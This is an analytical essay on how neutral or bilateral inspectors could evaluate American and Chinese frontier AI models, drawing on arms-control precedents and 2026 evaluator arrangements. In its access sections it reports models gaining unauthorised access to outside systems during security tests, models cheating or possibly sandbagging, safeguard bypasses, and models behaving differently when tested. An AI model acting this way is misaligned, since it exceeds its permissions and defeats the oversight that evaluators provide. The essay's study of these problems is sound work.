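American intelligence used the mission for much more than the contacts with coup plotters that Coe and Vaynman describe. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that for three years American agents had used UNSCOM's remote camera system, without telling UNSCOM, to hide equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications. Iraq had already refused to let UNSCOM return after the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998.

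The UN tried to correct these faults in a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Iraqi oil sales funded its work. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in exchange. UNMOVIC began inspections in November 2002 and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its forbidden programmes. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own search teams later found no stockpiles.

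Iraq had good reason to distrust UNSCOM. UNMOVIC was more independent and its doubts were justified, but it could not persuade an American government that had largely made up its mind. A neutral AI inspectorate could similarly give Washington an accurate report on a Chinese laboratory and have no effect.

Iran's quarrel with the IAEA did similar damage, although Iran has not proved its main accusation. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was violating its nuclear inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency had given Israel a pretext. They also accused it of passing on the names of nuclear scientists, several of whom Israel had killed. The agency denied working for Israel.

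On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country within days. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany then brought back UN sanctions, and in November, after another critical vote by the agency's board, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones, and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In July 2026 the US House of Representatives voted, symbolically, to halt a new war with Iran.

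Iran could regard the inspectors as dangerous even if none of them were spies, because hostile governments could use their findings to justify an attack or choose targets. China would have the same fear if an AI inspectorate told Washington which Chinese data centre held a dangerous model.

### A neutral commission in Korea

The United States and China have agreed on neutral inspectors once before. In July 1953, an American general signed the Korean armistice for the UN forces, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders signed for the other side. The armistice barred both sides from building up their forces with new troops or weapons. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check this at ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South.

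The UN side chose two of the four members, Sweden and Switzerland, and the communist side chose the other two, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. Every inspection team drew half its officers from each pair.

The teams soon deadlocked. The Swiss and Swedes complained that they could not inspect properly in the North, and the Polish and Czechoslovak officers blocked investigations and findings that would have embarrassed the North. The UN side ended the inspections in the South in 1956. A year later it announced it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and in January 1958 American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea.

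North Korea forced the Czechoslovak delegation out in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after both countries had abandoned communism. It had apparently valued them as friends rather than as neutrals. Swedish and Swiss officers still serve at the border, so the commission remains a point of contact long after its inspections failed.

The commission had no way to break a tie. An AI inspectorate that needed both sides' nominees to agree on every finding could fail in the same way, even if it had excellent access.

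### The seismologists of 1986

American and Soviet scientists did better with a smaller task. In the mid-1980s their governments disagreed about whether seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could detect small underground nuclear tests well enough to verify a ban. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to test this. American scientists would place seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would do the same near the American site in Nevada.

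The first American station was recording by July. The scientists measured the background noise and how well vibrations travelled through the rock, which helped them estimate how small an explosion they could detect. The Soviet Union had stopped testing at the time. When it started again in 1987, it had the American instruments switched off during its tests, so the project was a trial of the method and did not verify a ban.

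Neither team was neutral, but each could read the other's data, and a seismometer's readings don't depend on who owns it. The American scientists also did not need the US government to conduct the inspection. In 1988 the two governments went further, and each let the other's experts measure the size of one nuclear explosion at its test site.

American and Chinese evaluators could try something comparable with one open-weight model from each country. Both teams would run the same tests on both models, compare their results and try to explain any differences. This would reveal no laboratory secrets, and each side would learn how much skill and good faith to expect from the other. They would still disagree about some results, because judging whether an answer would help a terrorist is harder than reading a seismometer.

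### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore has good relations with both governments, and companies from both countries do business there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened laboratories there within a year, while Chinese companies such as Tencent expanded (Ang, 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, Fortune). Singapore also has its own AI safety institute, so it could offer some expertise as well as offices.

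But a body in Singapore would still be vulnerable to pressure from Beijing, as the AI company Manus found. Its parent company moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in mid-2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the sale. It decided it had jurisdiction because Manus, though legally a Singapore company, still had operations in China.

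Beijing might treat an inspectorate more gently because it would not be selling Chinese technology to Americans. But the inspectorate would employ Chinese experts and hold information about Chinese models. Ang quotes an executive who says that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government. Beijing could therefore influence the inspectorate by deciding which experts could leave to work for it.

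On 12 June 2026, the United States asserted control in a different way by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

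The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again, but MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Read literally, the June order would have shut out the institute's British staff, although Britain is one of America's closest allies. The same order could have cut off a team of Singaporean and Swiss inspectors in the middle of a test.

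Rasser points out that American export law may not cover a foreigner's use of a model that stays on American servers, so a court might eventually have struck the order down. But the inspectors would have had to wait for the ruling. Their access agreement would need to exempt them from such orders in advance.

The dispute behind the order also shows why a trusted evaluator would be useful. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rasser, it remained unclear whether anyone else had checked the researchers' claim. He argues that the United States lacks a trusted, standard process for judging such cases.

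Switzerland has a longer record of neutrality. It hosts many international organisations, and American and Chinese officials held their 2024 talks on AI in Geneva. Its universities are strong in computer science, but many of its best AI specialists work for American companies in Zurich and would bring the conflicts of interest that a neutral country is supposed to avoid.

Not everyone still considers Switzerland neutral. In August 2022, after Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia, Russia refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying it was no longer a neutral state. Chinese officials might also remember Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, though never to China. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers'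 messages. Part of the company's appeal was that it was Swiss.

Either host country could provide offices, visas and legal protection for the inspectors' files. But neither could stop Washington from blocking foreigners' access to an American model, or Beijing from pressuring a Chinese inspector whose family lived in China.

### A United Nations body

A UN inspectorate would start with more legal protection than one set up by Singapore or Switzerland. The United States and China have both joined the 1946 convention that makes UN archives inviolable and gives UN officials immunity for their official acts. The UN Charter also forbids staff to take instructions from any government. The two countries pay similar shares of the UN's regular budget, 22% for the United States and about 20% for China, so neither would obviously be the main funder.

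The White House rejects international control of AI. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI over American objections. That panel only assesses research, and Washington would object far more to a UN body that tested unreleased American models.

Rules about independence also give limited protection to individual officials. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, a Chinese official who was then president of Interpol, and a Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. An AI inspector who made a damaging finding would know that either power could punish officials of an international body.

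The UN would also need to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Governments could lend it experts, as they did with UNSCOM, but those experts' careers would then depend on the governments that lent them.

### The network of AI institutes

Competence is easiest to find in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and Britain is its coordinator in 2026. China is not among the members listed by UK AISI, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

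Most of the network's members are American allies, so Beijing would see its inspections as inspections by the other side. Beijing would see the American review agency that Rasser proposes the same way, even if allied countries eventually recognised its results. That recognition could spare companies from repeating tests in several countries, but it would not give China a reason to trust the results.

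China could join the network, or the network could invite Chinese scientists to help design particular tests. Inviting scientists would be easier, since ten members would not have to agree on admitting a rival. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so each side may end up with a body that the other regards as partisan.

Some of the network's ideas about good testing would not suit a confidential inspectorate. Its members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the results, but they have not agreed on how much to share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. A confidential inspectorate could publish its general methods and have a second internal team repeat the tests, but outsiders would have to trust both teams.

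### Private evaluators

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has the skills for the role and does not belong to a government. It says it takes no money from the laboratories that build those models. In 2026 it investigated a break-in at Hugging Face by a system using OpenAI's models.

Curi reports that critics then attacked some of the evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR.

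These ties don't show that METR got anything wrong, but they can easily turn a dispute about a finding into a dispute about the people who made it. Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. If American evaluators cannot convince their own government that they are independent of those companies, they will have even more trouble persuading Beijing that they are independent of the United States.

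Other private evaluators would have the same problem. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, evaluates AI for its clients, but no Chinese laboratory would want the company to evaluate its models. Laboratories in California would be just as unwilling to use a Chinese company with similar links to the Chinese government.

### Two partisans or one neutral

Since every candidate looks partisan to somebody, the two governments could instead send openly partisan inspectors, one American and one Chinese, to examine each laboratory together. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' database shows that states in bilateral arms control treaties have nearly always preferred to inspect each other. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, but Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Government inspectors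 would at least not be selling a competing product.

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why a biased mediator can be more believable than a neutral one. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to reassure both sides, even falsely, so neither side can rely on those reassurances. A government has more reason to listen when its own ally tells it to hold back. Similarly, Beijing might doubt a neutral inspector who cleared an American laboratory, but it would be less likely to doubt a Chinese inspector.

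In the earlier example, a clean report from good inspectors lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of a breach from 30% to 8%. If Beijing believes that one in five of the supposedly neutral inspectors secretly works for Washington and would clear any American laboratory, a clean report lowers the estimate only to 14%. If Beijing suspects half the inspectors, the estimate falls only to 21%.

If an equally skilled Chinese inspector who has done the tests must also sign every clean report, Beijing no longer has to worry about who employs the other inspectors, and the estimate falls to 8% again.

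A refusal to sign would be less informative. Suppose Beijing tells the Chinese inspector to refuse to sign three in ten of the reports in which the tests found nothing wrong. A European government that also started at 30% would raise its estimate only to 52% after a refusal, compared with 87% after an honest bad report. Partisans are therefore more convincing when they clear the other side than when they accuse it.

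The two inspectors might also agree for bad reasons. Both governments might want to keep models that can break into foreign computer networks, and tell their inspectors to overlook them. Neither inspector would represent people in Europe, India or Brazil, who could be victims of the same models. A neutral member of the team could object, if the agreement let that person report to someone other than the two governments.

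Argentina and Brazil have made a version of cross-inspection work. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so other governments do not have to trust the two of them. But Argentina and Brazil had already largely ended their nuclear rivalry, whereas American and Chinese companies are still competing to build better models.

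A tribunal that the United States and Iran created in 1981 is a closer precedent for two hostile states. It settles claims from the Iranian revolution and the hostage crisis. Each country appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three, who come from neither country. In 1984 two of the Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, but the tribunal went on to resolve thousands of claims. A majority can decide a case, so neither country's appointees can block a decision alone, as members of the Korean commission could. The tribunal also had a fund of Iranian money to pay successful American claimants, and an AI inspectorate would have no such fund.

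An American, a Chinese and a third inspector could test AI models together. Any two could issue a finding, and an inspector who disagreed could attach a dissent. Beijing would know whether its own inspector agreed, and neither government could block a report alone. The third inspector would face heavy pressure in every dispute, so the two governments would have to choose that person before anyone knew which laboratory the team would visit.

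The US government would also have to let the Chinese inspector use the models. In June 2026 it did not even let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos.

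## What an evaluator must see to find a dangerous model

An inspector whom both governments trust can still look in the wrong place, as Rossel did at Theresienstadt. Premise 6 is that the access on offer would let a competent team find a serious danger if there is one. In 2026 outside evaluators got much deeper access to the leading American laboratories than before, so there is now some evidence on this premise, nearly all of it from American and British testers working with American companies.

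### The visiting rules in a laboratory

The ICRC insists on reaching every place of detention and all the premises that serve the detainees. The equivalent in an AI laboratory is access to every model above an agreed size, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models, and the company's most capable model on 15 July was an internal one called Model 2. Inspectors who could test only Anthropic's products would have missed it.

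The ICRC registers detainees so that none can disappear unnoticed. A laboratory could similarly give inspectors an inventory of its models, with a digital fingerprint for each, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if they change. Inspectors could then recognise a model on their next visit, or ask where it had gone. Laboratories also save many intermediate copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so the agreement would have to specify which ones to list. A dishonest laboratory could leave a model out, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice unless they could compare the inventory with records of what the data centres had been running.

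The equivalent of private interviews with detainees would be unsupervised talks with staff whom the inspectors choose. Engineers know which test results worried them and which models their colleagues use every day. An engineer interviewed in front of a manager would have some of the same reasons for caution as a prisoner interviewed in front of a guard, although the engineer risks losing his job rather than being beaten.

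Evaluators return to test the model again after each major change, such as further training, new software tools or weaker safeguards. In a June progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) wrote that for risks from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. Staff may use a model for months before its release, so a test on release day can come too late.

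An important difference is that inspectors can't rely on a model to describe its own abilities, whereas a detainee usually knows that guards have beaten him and can tell a delegate in private. Inspectors therefore have to draw out a model's abilities by experiment, and which experiments they can run depends on their level of access.

### What each level of access can reveal

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The British defence think tank RUSI published the study, which Google supported.

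With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. Suppose a model can plan an attack that would disable a power station's controls, but the company has trained it to refuse requests for such a plan. If the tester asks for one and the model refuses, she learns that the safeguard withstood her requests, but not whether the model could plan the attack. That ability would matter a great deal if a thief copied the weights and removed the safeguard.

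The company can narrow this gap by switching some safeguards off, without showing the tester anything inside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with some safeguards off, in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden flag from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

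A tester's chance of seeing bad behaviour depends on the number of runs. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, a tester who tried the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of seeing no problem. After ten runs, that chance would still have been about 10%. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs.

Grey-box access gives testers a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it assigns to possible next words. Companies may also show testers the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. In the power station example, the reasoning might show that the model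 had worked out an attack and then decided to give a useless answer. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer.

With white-box access, testers have the model's weights. They can retrain the model a little so that it stops refusing, then repeat a request it refused before. If it now produces a working attack, it already had the ability or was very close to it. If it still fails, the testers may have retrained it badly. Testers can also study the patterns inside the network, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights.

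An exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025 suggests that deeper access helps evaluators find hidden aims. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and they all knew that something was wrong with the model, which real inspectors would not.

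Hurel and colleagues count development documents and training data as part of white-box access. Internal records deserve separate treatment, though, because a company can open its records and keep the weights closed. Records show how staff use a model and what has already gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a batch that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

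No outside tester could run 481 million tests, so records of a model's use are probably the best way to find rare misbehaviour. In this case, METR's request helped even before METR had read anything. But records cover only what people have already asked a model to do. If nobody at the laboratory has asked for an attack on a power station, the transcripts won't show whether the model could carry one out.

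### What evaluators get in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. It can get a model with safeguards removed, as the test of Mythos 5 shows. It can also publish embarrassing results, as it did in August when it reported the Mythos 5 incident itself.

In the United States, CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2025 the government shifted CAISI's focus to national security, including a search for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' AI systems. Under the White House's June order, agencies are developing a test of models' hacking ability, but the test is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it would catch a dangerous model. Beijing would therefore learn very little from hearing that an American model had passed.

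Private evaluators disclose more about their terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. The private report resembles the ICRC's first step, but METR then published its conclusions. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

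Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Its stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), reports that the six-member team has company computers and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details because, it says, some information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive.

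OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

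METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It may search for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

These arrangements also bear on premise 2. The ICRC tells the public that it has visited but keeps its conclusions private, whereas METR publishes its conclusions and keeps some of the evidence private. Several American companies have admitted evaluators on METR's terms, so they did not require complete secrecy in exchange for access. But the companies chose those evaluators themselves, and they might demand more secrecy from a team that included Chinese inspectors.

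They can also send the evaluators away. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Any country at peace can likewise withdraw the authority it grants the ICRC. But the ICRC has had more than a century to make expelling it look bad, while METR is much newer and lacks the ICRC's legal immunity.

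### Models that anyone can download

Inspectors don't need a company's permission to test a model whose weights are public. They can download it, run it on their own computers, retrain it and repeat a test as often as they can afford, without the company seeing the questions. METR (2025) listed Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models it had evaluated that year, alongside models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's comparison of American models with DeepSeek's also relied on DeepSeek's weights being public.

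This gives American evaluators white-box access to some of China's best models, but published weights leave out a good deal. The developer may run the model for its own customers with different safeguards and tools. Downloaders usually don't get the training data, which helped three of the teams in Anthropic's exercise. The developer may also have a stronger model that it has not published and may never publish. A downloaded model therefore shows only the minimum its developer can do, and the developer's full capabilities could be considerably greater.

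Washington could download a Chinese company's older models to check whether the company's public claims about them were accurate. But it could learn about the models in use inside the laboratory only if the company or the Chinese government gave someone access.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has published the best available account of how private evidence can change an evaluator's judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its reasons were roughly that its models probably lacked the ability to do serious harm covertly, that its training had probably not produced severe hidden misalignment, and that its monitoring and security would probably stop much of the harm any such misalignment caused.

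Anthropic gave METR the internal version of its Risk Report and published a version with some material removed. METR gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. The employee-like access that Anthropic had announced on 15 October did not cover this review, because they had agreed to do it before the announcement.

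Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The private material contained examples, missing from the public version, that made the reviewers more worried about one part of the argument. They came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring but might still have reached the same overall conclusion. That conclusion also won't hold for long, because if limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, each more capable model needs a new assessment.

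Readers can't see the examples, so they must trust METR to have interpreted them sensibly. METR relied on Anthropic's internal report being accurate and reasonably complete, because it did not test the models or interview staff for this review.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and METR says it responded to the company's comments with only minor wording changes, clarifications and some improvements to its methodology, and didn't change its conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but if a company blocked a review, the public might never hear of it. An ICRC delegate's report is also private, but the authority that receives it can't stop the ICRC from making a public statement later.

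A larger study followed on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

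METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions.

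In one case, the public and private versions of a claim differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

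The public statement may have been accurate, but it omitted how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger study, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rival government told only that risk was low would not learn of this second finding, which it might care about more.

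### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, so it matters what happens to employees who talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

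*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

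OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a breach of trust. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

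Outsiders can't settle this from the two accounts, which may both be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information the company has not cleared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but also an interest in controlling what evaluators hear. The researchers have reason to describe their dismissal in a way that favors them.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. The letter warned that how people talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. Nobody has measured this fear, but an engineer who isn't sure what he may tell METR now has a good reason to tell it less.

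OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo only partly solves the problem. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but a company asked to confirm a particular statement can often guess who made it. ICRC delegates, by contrast, may pass on a detainee's account only with the detainee's consent.

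An international body would need clearer rules than these. The laboratory could agree in advance on the subjects that inspectors may ask about, and promise not to punish anyone for answering. The duty to protect a secret would then pass to the inspector who heard it. The host government would have to make the same promise, because an engineer who described a model with military uses could otherwise be prosecuted. These promises would not cover an employee who gave the same information to a competitor or a newspaper.

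### When a good test gives the wrong answer

Even with excellent access, inspectors may test a different model from the one the laboratory uses. The laboratory could deceive them with a weaker version, or retrain the model in good faith a week after they left. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, notes that repeating a company's own tests may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often difficult to obtain. Inspectors can check that two copies match by comparing fingerprints of their weights, if they are also allowed to fingerprint the copy in daily use.

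Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its risk report that this may happen more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only during tests it detected would pass all of them. Inspectors can make their tests more realistic or study records of ordinary work, though neither method is certain to work on a capable model.

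These weaknesses compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model has a 90% chance of appearing in the inventory, that the inspectors then have a 90% chance of testing the version in use, and that their tests then have an 80% chance of revealing the danger. The chance of finding it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. In the earlier example, a clean report from inspectors who caught 80% of breaches lowered Beijing's estimate from 30% to 8%. If these inspectors also wrongly flagged 5% of compliant laboratories, as in that example, their clean report would lower the estimate only to about 14%.

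### Access without evidence

Some critics think the debate about access misses the main difficulty. Brookings, in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), asks how to make the results of evaluators' access useful. Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model that scores well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to do well on the test.

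Her objection is strongest for misalignment and weaker for hacking, where a model either breaks into the target or doesn't. Even for hacking, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a capture-the-flag exercise may measure skill at puzzles instead of skill at real attacks. An inspectorate could reasonably begin by testing for dangerous abilities and make weaker claims about a model's intentions.

METR's earlier work supports part of the objection. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public material, including the results of a staff survey. METR found the survey too small and its questions too crude to show much about overall risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based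 only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The access let METR find out how weak the company's proof of safety was, but it did not prove that the model was safe. This is useful to a laboratory that wants to improve its methods, but less so to a rival government, which wants to know whether the model is dangerous and might learn only that nobody can yet be sure.

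Cotra's remedy is to make the evidence public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop better standards. A body modelled on the ICRC would instead keep its evidence private, perhaps for decades, and the rest of the field might learn very little of what its inspectors discovered. It could partly address this by publishing its methods and mistakes without naming the models.

It could also measure how often its inspectors succeed. A laboratory would plant a known fault in some copies of a model, as Anthropic did in its 2025 exercise, and give them to the inspectors mixed with normal copies, without saying which were which. If the inspectors found eight faults out of ten, there would be evidence for the 80% in the example. Both governments could see that figure without learning anything about a real model. It would still probably overstate the inspectors' ability, because people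 can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

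## Protecting secrets during an inspection

An inspector who has a model's weights can find dangers she would miss by only sending prompts, but she could also steal the model. Premise 7 is that an inspection leaves the laboratory's secrets as safe as before.

The ICRC has an easier task in prisons, because what a detaining power most wants to hide is usually the abuse that the delegates have come to find. A well-run prison therefore has little to fear from a visit. Inspecting an AI laboratory is riskier for the company, even if the laboratory is well run, because the model that the inspectors examine is also the company's most valuable asset.

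### What each side needs to hide

Inspectors also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The main secrets in an AI inspection would be these.

| Secret | Who wants to keep it | From whom | What a leak would cost |
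|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The laboratory and the host state | Everyone outside, including the inspectors | Anyone who copies them has the model |
| Architecture and training methods | The laboratory | Competitors and the rival state | A competitor can build a similar model more cheaply |
| Training data | The laboratory | Competitors, and people who might sue over the use of their work | A lost advantage, or a lawsuit |
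| Details of the safeguards | The laboratory | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Attackers learn how to get round them |
| Test questions and scoring methods | The inspectors | The laboratory | The laboratory can train the model to pass |
| Findings about dangerous abilities | The laboratory, the host state and the inspectors | Criminals and hostile governments | Attackers learn which model to steal, or how to misuse it |

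Training methods can be worth stealing even without the weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for the same performance about every eight months. At that pace, a company that learned a year's worth of a competitor's discoveries could match an existing model with about 35% of the computation it would otherwise need. Such savings would be especially useful to Chinese laboratories that are short of advanced chips.

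Inspectors can learn some of these methods without seeing the weights. Testers with grey-box access may receive the scores a model assigns to possible next words, and researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from such scores.

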